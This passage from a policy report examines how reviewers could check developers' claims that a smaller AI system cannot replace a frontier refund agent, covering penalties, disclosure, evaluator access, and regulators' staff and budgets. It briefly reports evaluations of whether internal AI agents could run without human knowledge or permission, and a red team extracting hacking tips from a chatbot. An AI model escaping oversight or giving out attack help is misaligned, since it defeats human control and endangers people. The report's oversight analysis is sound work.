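| 50% | $380 million | $60 million | $20 million |
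| 80% | $230 million | $30 million | $5 million |

A detection rate of 20% is plausible. In the home-care case, a reviewer who had tested Qwen3-8B only as downloaded would have missed an alternative that worked after training. Detection is even harder if the law punishes only deliberate lies, because the reviewer must both build a working alternative and prove that the developer knew one was possible.

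The calculation leaves out honest error. A developer that sincerely believes its claim does not expect a penalty, so the size of the penalty does not influence it. A penalty for careless claims would at least give the developer a reason to check its claim.

It also leaves out wrongful rejection. Suppose the reviewer audits every claim, detects 20% of the false ones and imposes an $80 million penalty, which is just enough to deter lying. A developer with a true claim that is also worth $20 million can expect to gain $15 million by filing if the reviewer wrongly rejects and penalizes 5% of true claims, but nothing if the reviewer does this to 20% of them. At 20%, honest and dishonest developers are equally likely to be penalized, so any penalty large enough to deter false claims will also deter true ones. Large fines are therefore a poor substitute for auditors who can tell true claims from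 false ones.

Some omissions make lying look less attractive than it is. For example, a developer may keep the profits it made before it was caught. Others make lying look more attractive than it is, since a former employee or a rival's small model could expose a false claim that no auditor noticed.

### Whether suspicion can make developers disclose

Reviewers might need fewer audits if developers had a reason to volunteer the evidence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for why a seller might have such a reason. In the simplest version, the seller knows how good a product is and can stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

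The argument carries over to infeasibility claims. Suppose four developers each want to keep using a frontier model to handle refund claims, and their best smaller systems settle 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% of claims correctly. The developer with the 70% result publishes it, because it has the strongest case for keeping the frontier model. The reviewer now knows that the other three average 85%. The developer with the 80% result does not want the reviewer to think its smaller system is that good, so it publishes too. The remaining two average 87.5%, so the developer with the 85% result publishes for the same reason. Only the developer with the 90% result is still silent, and the reviewer can infer that its smaller system is the best of the four.

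The argument needs all of the following premises:

1. The developer has evidence about the alternative, and the reviewer knows that it does.
2. The reviewer can confirm that whatever the developer discloses is true and complete.
3. Disclosure costs the developer little.
4. Both sides agree on which results support the claim.
5. The reviewer assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the claim, and can reject the claim on that basis.

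If these conditions all hold, developers with good evidence will disclose it, and the reviewer can reject the remaining claims. The conditions hold unevenly for AI developers.

Many developers may never have tried a smaller system, so they may not have the evidence. A developer can then say it has nothing to disclose, and the reviewer cannot tell whether this is an excuse. If the law required developers to run a trial, they could no longer use this excuse.

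A reviewer with access to both systems can rerun a reported test, but nobody can rerun six months of failed engineering. It is also harder to check that a report is complete than that its statements are true, because a developer can leave out one of its eight trials without writing anything false. Published material rarely helps, since according to Brundage and colleagues it seldom gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

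Some disclosures would harm a developer much more than others. A success rate on refund claims gives away very little, but details of an unreleased model could be valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. A developer might therefore withhold the evidence for a true claim, and a suspicious reviewer would wrongly reject the claim. Showing the evidence only to the reviewer, under a confidentiality agreement, would solve part of this problem.

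Agreement about what counts as good evidence is the easiest premise to satisfy, because the worse the alternative performs, the stronger the developer's case usually is. The exceptions are systems that do better on one kind of mistake and worse on another, and setting a separate limit for each kind would deal with those.

The premise about rejection depends on the law. If a safety institute has no legal powers, the developer loses nothing by staying silent, however suspicious the institute is. A regulator that has to prove the claim false is in a similar position. Suspicion gives the developer a reason to disclose only if unsupported claims fail, which requires the developer to bear the burden of proof.

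US regulators have used a version of this approach. According to Harrington and colleagues, the conventional wisdom is that agencies propose fairly strict rules and expect to soften them later. Agency staff often justify this as a way to pressure industries that are reluctant to reveal their costs. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined. It is hard to know how many came from new evidence and how many from lobbying.

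### How accurate past forecasts have been

A reviewer without access to the facts might instead ask how often companies have been right when they said a safety rule would be impossible or ruinous. The closest evidence comes from US pollution and workplace safety rules, but most of it concerns regulators' forecasts rather than companies'.

When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a new workplace standard, it has to show that the standard is technically and economically feasible. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which did research for Congress, compared OSHA's forecasts for eight standards with what happened in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*. It found that the standards OSHA had judged feasible usually were, with a few exceptions. In many cases, companies spent considerably less to comply than OSHA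 had expected, often using newer methods that its analysis had not emphasized.

The direct costs of the rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make PVC plastic, were only 20% to 25% of OSHA's forecast. OSHA had not foreseen a new way of stripping the gas from the plastic, which a company commercialized within a year of the rule. OSHA also overestimated the cost of regulating formaldehyde because it overlooked an important substitute.

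The published version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington et al., 2000) covers 28 rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of three. These overestimates are weaker evidence for discounting pessimistic forecasts than they appear, because total costs can come out low when companies do less than a rule requires. OSHA's rule on coke ovens cost far less than expected largely because many companies did not fully comply.

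Unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, avoid this problem, and the bias mostly disappears when federal regulators estimate them. In the 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency together overestimated unit costs for six rules, underestimated them for six and got seven about right. The consistent overestimates were for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, and left companies free to choose how to comply. The cheapest solution is harder to predict when companies can choose from many.

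Evidence on industry's own forecasts is thinner. In a 1980 study described by Harrington and colleagues, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with later figures. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But the study used figures for whole sectors, which Harrington and colleagues doubt were suitable for the comparison.

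The best-known industry error concerns sulfur dioxide, a pollutant from coal-fired power stations. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions reached $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. The industry was badly wrong, but this does not show that it was lying. Part of the difference came from better pollution filters, and part from railroad deregulation, which made low-sulfur coal easier to get.

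In other cases, a company that warned of trouble would have been right. OSHA expected new smelting technology to help companies meet its 1978 limit on lead exposure. The only US smelter using one of the new processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" when the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the rule. Companies relied on respirators and other protective measures, and lead levels still exceeded the limit in 1994. When the Environmental Protection Agency banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but greatly overestimated how well the substitutes would work. It later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

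Forecasts about chemicals also go out of date, although more slowly than claims about small AI models. In 1986, nobody could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially. From 1991, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners in place of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Harrington and colleagues point out that when protests delay a rule, the industry has more time to find cheaper methods, which makes its original estimate look less reasonable than it was.

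This record justifies asking for proof, but not applying a standard discount, such as halving every cost developers report. Harrington and colleagues could include only rules that had a follow-up study, and they worry that their sample favors rules prone to overestimates. OSHA's good record on feasibility also comes from standards it went ahead with, so it cannot show whether companies were right about the ones OSHA weakened or abandoned.

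Developers' incentives are a better reason to doubt their claims. Suppose that 100 developers are considering claiming infeasibility, and that the claim would be true for 50 of them. If all 50 file, and 40 of the others do too, only 56% of the claims that reach the reviewer are true. The reviewer therefore learns very little from the fact that a developer has filed a claim, however accurate industry forecasts were in the past.

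How much reviewers discount a claim should depend on the work behind it. A developer that hands over complete records of a six-month effort with several small models deserves a good deal of trust, even though it benefits from being believed. One that made a single attempt with an off-the-shelf model deserves very little.

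## What access reviewers need and what developers grant

To check the claim about the refund agent, a reviewer would need five things:

- the task specification, including the returns policy that the agent applies and the limit for each kind of mistake
- a sample of real refund claims, with the order and delivery records that show what the right decision was
- the records of the developer's own trials of smaller or more restricted systems, including the failures
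- the developer's test tools, such as a copy of the retailer's payment system in which an agent can issue refunds without moving real money
- permission to fine-tune a smaller model on the agent's past decisions

With extra work, the reviewer could replace some of these. An engineer can build a mock payment system, and the retailer should have its own copy of the refund claims, but only the developer has the trial records.

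The list leaves out the frontier model's internal parameters, which a rival would most like to steal. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want white-box access to these parameters so they can inspect or retrain the model, because some abilities appear only after retraining. The refund reviewer doesn't need that access, since the review covers only how well the agent settles claims as the retailer uses it. But the reviewer does need records of the developer's abandoned projects, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has little reason to request.

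### What black-box access can settle

Black-box access, meaning access only to a system's inputs and outputs, is enough for a reviewer to measure the current agent by submitting claims and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. If the reviewer can also change the agent's tools, they can test how the frontier model performs under each of two of the alternative's three restrictions, no internet access and a refund cap.

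Many frontier models are sold publicly, so a reviewer might simply buy this access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that safeguards on commercial versions can hide a model's capabilities, and that request limits may prevent statistically significant results. The request limits would probably be the bigger problem for the refund test, which might need 3,000 claims to produce a result, with many calls to the model for each claim.

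The reviewer must also be sure to test the version that the retailer uses. A developer could supply a newer model or let the agent work longer on each claim, which would make the alternative look worse by comparison than it is in practice. Mixing test claims into the retailer's ordinary traffic would make either much harder, because the developer could not easily tell which claims were tests.

Reviewers need deeper access to get the best performance from the smaller model. Charnock and colleagues call a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, grey-box access. A reviewer would usually need those probabilities to adjust the confidence level at which a model acts. Fine-tuning counts as white-box access. With an open model such as Qwen3-8B, a reviewer gets both kinds of access by downloading the model. The developer's permission matters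 if the best candidate is the developer's own small model, or if the training examples have to come from the developer's logs.

| What the reviewer wants to establish | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| How well the current agent settles claims | Black-box access to the version in use, and real claims |
| Whether the frontier model can manage without the internet or with a refund cap | Black-box access, control over the agent's tools, and real claims |
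| Whether an open small model can do the job after training | Real claims and past decisions, but no access to the developer's models |
| Whether the developer's own small model can do the job | Permission to fine-tune that model, and the same claims and decisions |
| How hard the developer tried | Trial records, computing records and interviews with staff |
| What the alternative would cost | The developer's and the retailer's accounts |

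Testing cannot answer the question about the developer's effort, so a reviewer without the records is much less likely to catch a false claim. In the earlier example with a $50 million penalty, a reviewer who detected only 20% of false claims could not deter the developer. Suppose this reviewer has only black-box access, and also reading the trial records would raise the detection rate to 60% (an invented figure). Auditing half of all claims would then be enough to deter the developer.

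### Refuting a claim without the developer's help

Sometimes a reviewer needs nothing from the developer, because anyone can try to build a working alternative on an open model. METR lists several evaluations of open DeepSeek and Qwen models that it carried out without the companies' involvement.

For the refund agent, an engineer could download a small model, train it on the retailer's past decisions and give it the courier's nightly file of delivery records. If that model comes within the performance margin at an acceptable cost, the infeasibility claim is false, regardless of the developer's records. A company that sells small models would have a commercial reason to pay for the attempt.

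The weak point is the test data, because if the engineer invents the refund claims, the developer can fairly object that real customers are vaguer and more devious. The retailer can answer that objection by supplying real refund claims, unless its contract with the developer forbids this. A law on infeasibility claims should probably override such terms, since they would let a developer block the easiest way of checking its claim.

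An outsider also needs to know what counts as success. If the developer has never published the task specification or the margin, it can respond to any demonstration by saying that the real task is harder. A failed attempt by an outsider proves very little, so confirming an infeasibility claim takes much more access than refuting one.

### Two ways of grading access

The EU has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code does not explain what this means in practice, beyond saying that appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They propose three access levels to match those terms:

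| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation's results |

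The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they note that the standards may change.

None of these levels fits the refund claim very well, because the reviewer needs only AL1 access to the frontier model but something like AL3 information. This isn't a serious flaw in the proposal, since Charnock and colleagues first treat model access, information and time separately, and a reviewer could ask for a different combination. But the information they mention, such as training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, all concerns the model under evaluation, and a reviewer of an infeasibility claim also needs information about the systems that the developer tried and dropped.

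Reviewers may find time harder to get than information. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically receive days of access rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week might be enough to score the refund agent, but not to train a small model over several rounds. A reviewer who has to stop early is more likely to find that the alternative falls short, so a tight deadline favors the developer. The reviewer can relieve some of this pressure by training an open model on the retailer's records before access begins.

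Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mostly describe the properties of a particular system. They recommend AAL-1, the lowest, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-2, an auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible.

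The limits on assurance affect the trial records most. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that a developer had held back a successful trial. Auditors today can make such deception riskier by comparing the list of trials with the computing records, where every training run should appear, and by asking engineers in private what they worked on. But if neither check reveals a missing trial, they still cannot certify that the records are complete. A reviewer who builds an alternative, as the auditor of Upstart's credit model did, depends much less on the developer's honesty.

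### What developers have granted

In early 2023, outside evaluation was informal. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under a non-disclosure agreement. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it says it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI did not give METR the final version of GPT-4 or let it fine-tune the versions it had. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that the evaluators would need to test the final version and do their own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgment. The same restrictions would ruin a test of the smaller refund system, which may work only after fine-tuning.

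In 2025, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made the evaluators more confident that their test results were not misleading. A checklist would be an easy first step for infeasibility claims too. Reviewers could use it to ask whether the developer fine-tuned the smaller model, on how many examples, and whether anyone at the company had recommended using that model.

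#### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

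METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR wrote the public version, and the companies had no right to approve it. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had a good deal of influence:

- Any of them could leave the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the release of its information.
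- They could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR needed good working relationships with the companies. It says that this affected some of its judgments, including how hard it fought redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

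METR admits that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Developers' right to withdraw quietly would be most damaging in a review of infeasibility claims, because those whose claims were failing would be the most likely to withdraw. A reviewer should therefore treat withdrawal as a failure to support the claim.

#### Reviews of Anthropic

Access has allowed evaluators to disagree publicly with a developer. In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Much of Anthropic's evidence was unpublished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions internal test suites and a survey about how models were used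 within the company, which Anthropic's report only summarized. A review of an infeasibility claim could easily end the same way, finding that the developer's evidence is too weak rather than that the claim is false.

Between mid-August and late October 2026, Anthropic gave evaluators more internal data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the data included test scores for unreleased models and that the company also let the evaluators interview employees.

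METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, the evaluators could disclose that it had done so and whether any of their findings depended significantly on the missing material. They were free to publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They used a table to describe what was missing, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

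The same access supported a second disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. The third tier gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.

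Even in the third tier, reviewers get no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Under similar exclusions, a reviewer checking the developer's claim about refunds would have to get customers' refund claims from the retailer, because they are customer data. If the developer's lawyers had commissioned the trials of smaller systems, the developer might also argue that the results were privileged. A law on infeasibility claims would need to require developers that rely on their trials to disclose all of them.

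Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that evaluators of frontier models must be able to examine not only the models but also how the company trained them and how their safeguards work. Access to records of abandoned small models would be a fairly modest addition. But all of this access depends on the developer's consent, and the developers gave it for studies of models they already had. A developer has less reason to agree to a study that could force it to replace its product.

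### Legal powers to demand access

In the EU, the AI Office can order access to the refund agent without the developer's consent, but this power would mostly help it measure the current system. To get the trial records, it would have to word its request for information carefully. A request for "all evaluations of the refund agent" would miss every test of a smaller model, which is a different system. The AI Office would do better to ask for records of every attempt since a given date, successful or not, to handle refund claims with a smaller model, fewer tools or no internet access. It should also ask for the related computing records.

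The developer could object that the trial records are irrelevant to its legal duties, since the AI Act does not require an alternatives analysis. That objection would be weaker for a high-risk system, because records of a safer design that worked would be directly relevant to the developer's duty to reduce risks through design. The refund agent doesn't appear to be high-risk, so the AI Office might be able to learn how well the agent works but not what else the developer tried.

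Notified bodies have a different kind of leverage because a developer that needs a certificate has a strong reason to answer their questions. But these bodies would not assess the refund agent.

The UK has less legal power but more technical experience. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes a July report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies data and AI. The institute praises AISI's technical capacity but points out that it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. The institute proposes a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when models cause harm.

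Compulsory access to models would help a regulator check only part of an infeasibility claim. The regulator could score the refund agent and try the frontier model with fewer tools, but a paying customer might already be able to do both. To judge these claims, a UK regulator would also need the power to obtain trial records, cost data and samples of real cases, including from businesses that use the system.

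### Developers' objections and the possible safeguards

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator could leak trade secrets, misuse a model or work out its size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Arranging secure access also takes the developer's staff time.

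Most of the serious security risks come from deep access to a frontier model, which the refund review does not require. Trade secrets are a bigger concern, because the reviewer would see the agent's prompts, tools and running costs, and perhaps plans for an unreleased small model, any of which would help a competitor. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. But information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging its model's risks, according to a person familiar with earlier negotiations.

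#### On-site review

A developer can show outside reviewers confidential material without letting it leave the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one such review, which took place between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them.

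An on-site visit would be a good way to read trial records and cost data, which might take a few days. Any training of a small model should happen elsewhere, because two researchers with three weeks and borrowed laptops could not match a developer that had spent a year on its own system. The visit should be reserved for documents that the developer cannot safely send out. The reviewer should also be able to interview engineers alone, since they may be reluctant to admit in front of a colleague that a smaller model worked. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

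#### Confidentiality terms

Besides non-disclosure agreements, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and logs of who opened which file. Brundage and colleagues would let developers limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories.

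They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. This seems risky for trial records. A summary of eight trials might include the line "smaller models generally performed worse" but omit the one trial in which a smaller model succeeded, and the reviewer would have no way of noticing. The reviewer should at least be able to choose some of the original records and compare them with the summary.

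Confidentiality is a harder problem when the reviewer wants to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions to the October study in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the evaluators' work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried the evaluators. This argument is plausible for a frontier developer's research methods, but much less so for evidence that a small model can process refunds, because if that method spread, more retailers would use the safer system.

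Redactions matter less if a regulator makes the final decision, because the regulator can read the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend this in some cases, with a summary or redacted version for the public. But a rival that wants to show its small model can do the job needs to know the task specification, the margin and both systems' scores. These details reveal little about how the refund agent works, so a developer should have to publish them for its claim to be accepted.

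#### Controlled computing environments

Some methods let an evaluator work on a model or a set of records without taking a copy. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and the evaluator sends instructions through a restricted interface that can allow some grey-box and white-box tests. A reviewer could fine-tune the developer's own small model this way. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, can keep both the model and the evaluator's data private. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. With enclaves, for example, all the parties have to be online at the same time.

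The refund review could use a simpler arrangement, in which the retailer would put its refund records on a computer with no outside connection. The reviewer would bring in an open small model, train and test it on that computer, and leave with only the scores. The trained model would have to stay behind because it might have memorized customers' names and addresses.

The developer should not run that computer, since the test works best if the developer never sees the cases. But if the current agent runs on the developer's servers, every test claim will pass through them. Even if the developer cannot identify the test claims then, it may be able to once the results are released. The reviewer should therefore hold back some claims from both systems for the next review.

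## Staff, skills and money available to AI reviewers

Once a reviewer has the refund records, machine-learning engineers do most of the work of building the smaller system, training it and showing that the comparison is fair. A statistician has to draw the sample and judge whether the result settles the question. Someone who knows refunds has to say which decisions were right, because an engineer can't tell whether a retailer should have accepted a worn pair of boots. If the developer argues that the alternative costs too much, the reviewer also needs an accountant.

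Reviewers can easily find people who understand refunds, since every large retailer employs staff who settle claims. For other tasks, subject knowledge may be the hardest skill to get. Testing an alternative to an AI system that reads X-rays, for example, would take many hours of work by radiologists, whom hospitals also need.

No kind of reviewer has all these skills for the refund test. AISI has engineers and experienced experimenters, but they study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The same engineers could probably get a cheap model to settle refunds correctly every day, but that is closer to ordinary software development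 than to the work they practice.

Private evaluators such as METR have a similar mix of skills. The AI Office has lawyers and policy officials, and its safety unit has technical staff, many of them from cybersecurity. Notified bodies know the products they certify but have had little reason to train models.

### What the main reviewers have

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of the government testers. By its own figures from June 2026, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $89 million) a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, so it could easily train a small refund model.

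The institute's total headcount is less clear. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, probably counting only technical staff.

AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government will invest an additional £120 million in AISI. Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%. But AISI will also have to compete for engineers with a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for the unit.

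AISI's American counterpart is much smaller, with less than a third as many staff. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan spread over two years.

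CAISI's technical staff have a good reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but its management has been chaotic. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. In June the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. If a center that couldn't publish its assessments found that a small model could handle refunds, rival developers and retailers might never hear about it.

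Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts at the end of July were slightly lower, at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

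At about the same time, the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. If these were new posts, few went to the safety unit, because Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) still put the unit at only about 40 people in October. The Associated Press may instead have been describing the existing unit.

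| Reviewer | Capacity | Money | Power over developers | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff; around 250 staff in all in August 2025 | £66 million a year | None | June 2026 |
| CAISSI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's staff | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None | Staff mid-2026; budget November 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140 staff | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | Can demand information and access to models, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model | Staff mid-2026 |
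| AI Office safety unit | Over 40 staff, most of them technical | Part of the AI Office's budget | Works with the AI Office's powers | Mid-2026 |
| METR (private) | Seven assessments listed for January to September | No payment for risk assessments; developers supply access and tokens | None | September 2026 |

The seven assessments come from METR's own list. They range in scope from a review of one section of an Anthropic report to the four-company study of rogue agents, so the number is only a rough guide to how much METR can do.

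AISI therefore has the engineers to build an alternative but can't make a developer cooperate. The AI Office has legal powers and perhaps 40 people who could apply them to a technical question, and those people already have to supervise the most advanced models sold in the EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares them with the European Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team could draw on a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases.

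### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found recent AI Office job postings with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay very little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. AISI can't match company salaries either, but it pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000) to staff below its senior leaders. The AI Office is less able to raise an offer because EU pay scales are rigid.

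Nationality rules further limit whom the AI Office can hire. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that there are very few AI experts with European nationality. Many of them have left for the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

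Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025. According to tportal, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but had not worked directly on AI safety.

These obstacles have slowed recruitment but have not stopped it. The safety unit's early hires included researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, so some very capable people will accept the lower pay.

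Most estimates of the staff the office needs are several times the size of the safety unit. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units combined. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* suggests that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

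Planned recruitment would close only part of that gap. In late 2025, the AI Office planned to add 53 people, partly to centralize enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract agents during 2027, but the Commission can postpone or cancel them if the budget falls short. If all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have around 80 people, half of what Pour Demain recommends.

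The AI Office can also use outside experts. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) describes a panel of independent experts to advise the office and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act, and METR gives the office technical assistance. The panel could tell the office whether a test of the refund system was well designed, but the office would still need a team to spend months building the alternative. The power to appoint independent experts and auditors is more useful for that work, if enough of them are available.

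A small office can save effort if insiders tell it where to look. The Associated Press reports that the Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers in the technology industry. An engineer who reported that "we had a smaller model working last spring" could save the AI Office months of testing.

### Notified bodies and the postponed deadlines

A notified body that certifies medical devices employs people who understand the devices and the relevant standards. They may be able to judge whether a four-point drop in accuracy would matter to patients, which a machine-learning engineer usually could not. But they would have no experience building an alternative system.

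Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 gives notified bodies more time to recruit, but it also delays the income that would pay for recruitment. A commercial certifier earns little from AI Act assessments until developers need certificates, so it has little reason to hire expensive engineers in early 2027. If it waits until the work arrives, it will compete for staff with every other certifier.

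It is therefore unclear whether the delay will help. The delay would help more if the Commission soon told notified bodies which technical skills they will need and gave them some assurance of demand. A certifier could also keep a small permanent staff and hire a specialist firm for difficult cases, but this would work only if the firm had no ties to the developer.

### New audit laws and the supply of auditors

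American states are about to increase the demand for auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In California, AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns a formal role for private organizations in checking the safety of AI. None of the three measures is about infeasibility claims, but the audits would draw on many of the same people needed to evaluate those claims.

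Even a modest audit requirement would occupy a large share of the available specialists. Suppose ten developers each need an annual audit that takes five specialists four months (these numbers are invented). The audits would require 200 person-months a year, or about 17 full-time staff, which is more than 40% of the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than that unit.

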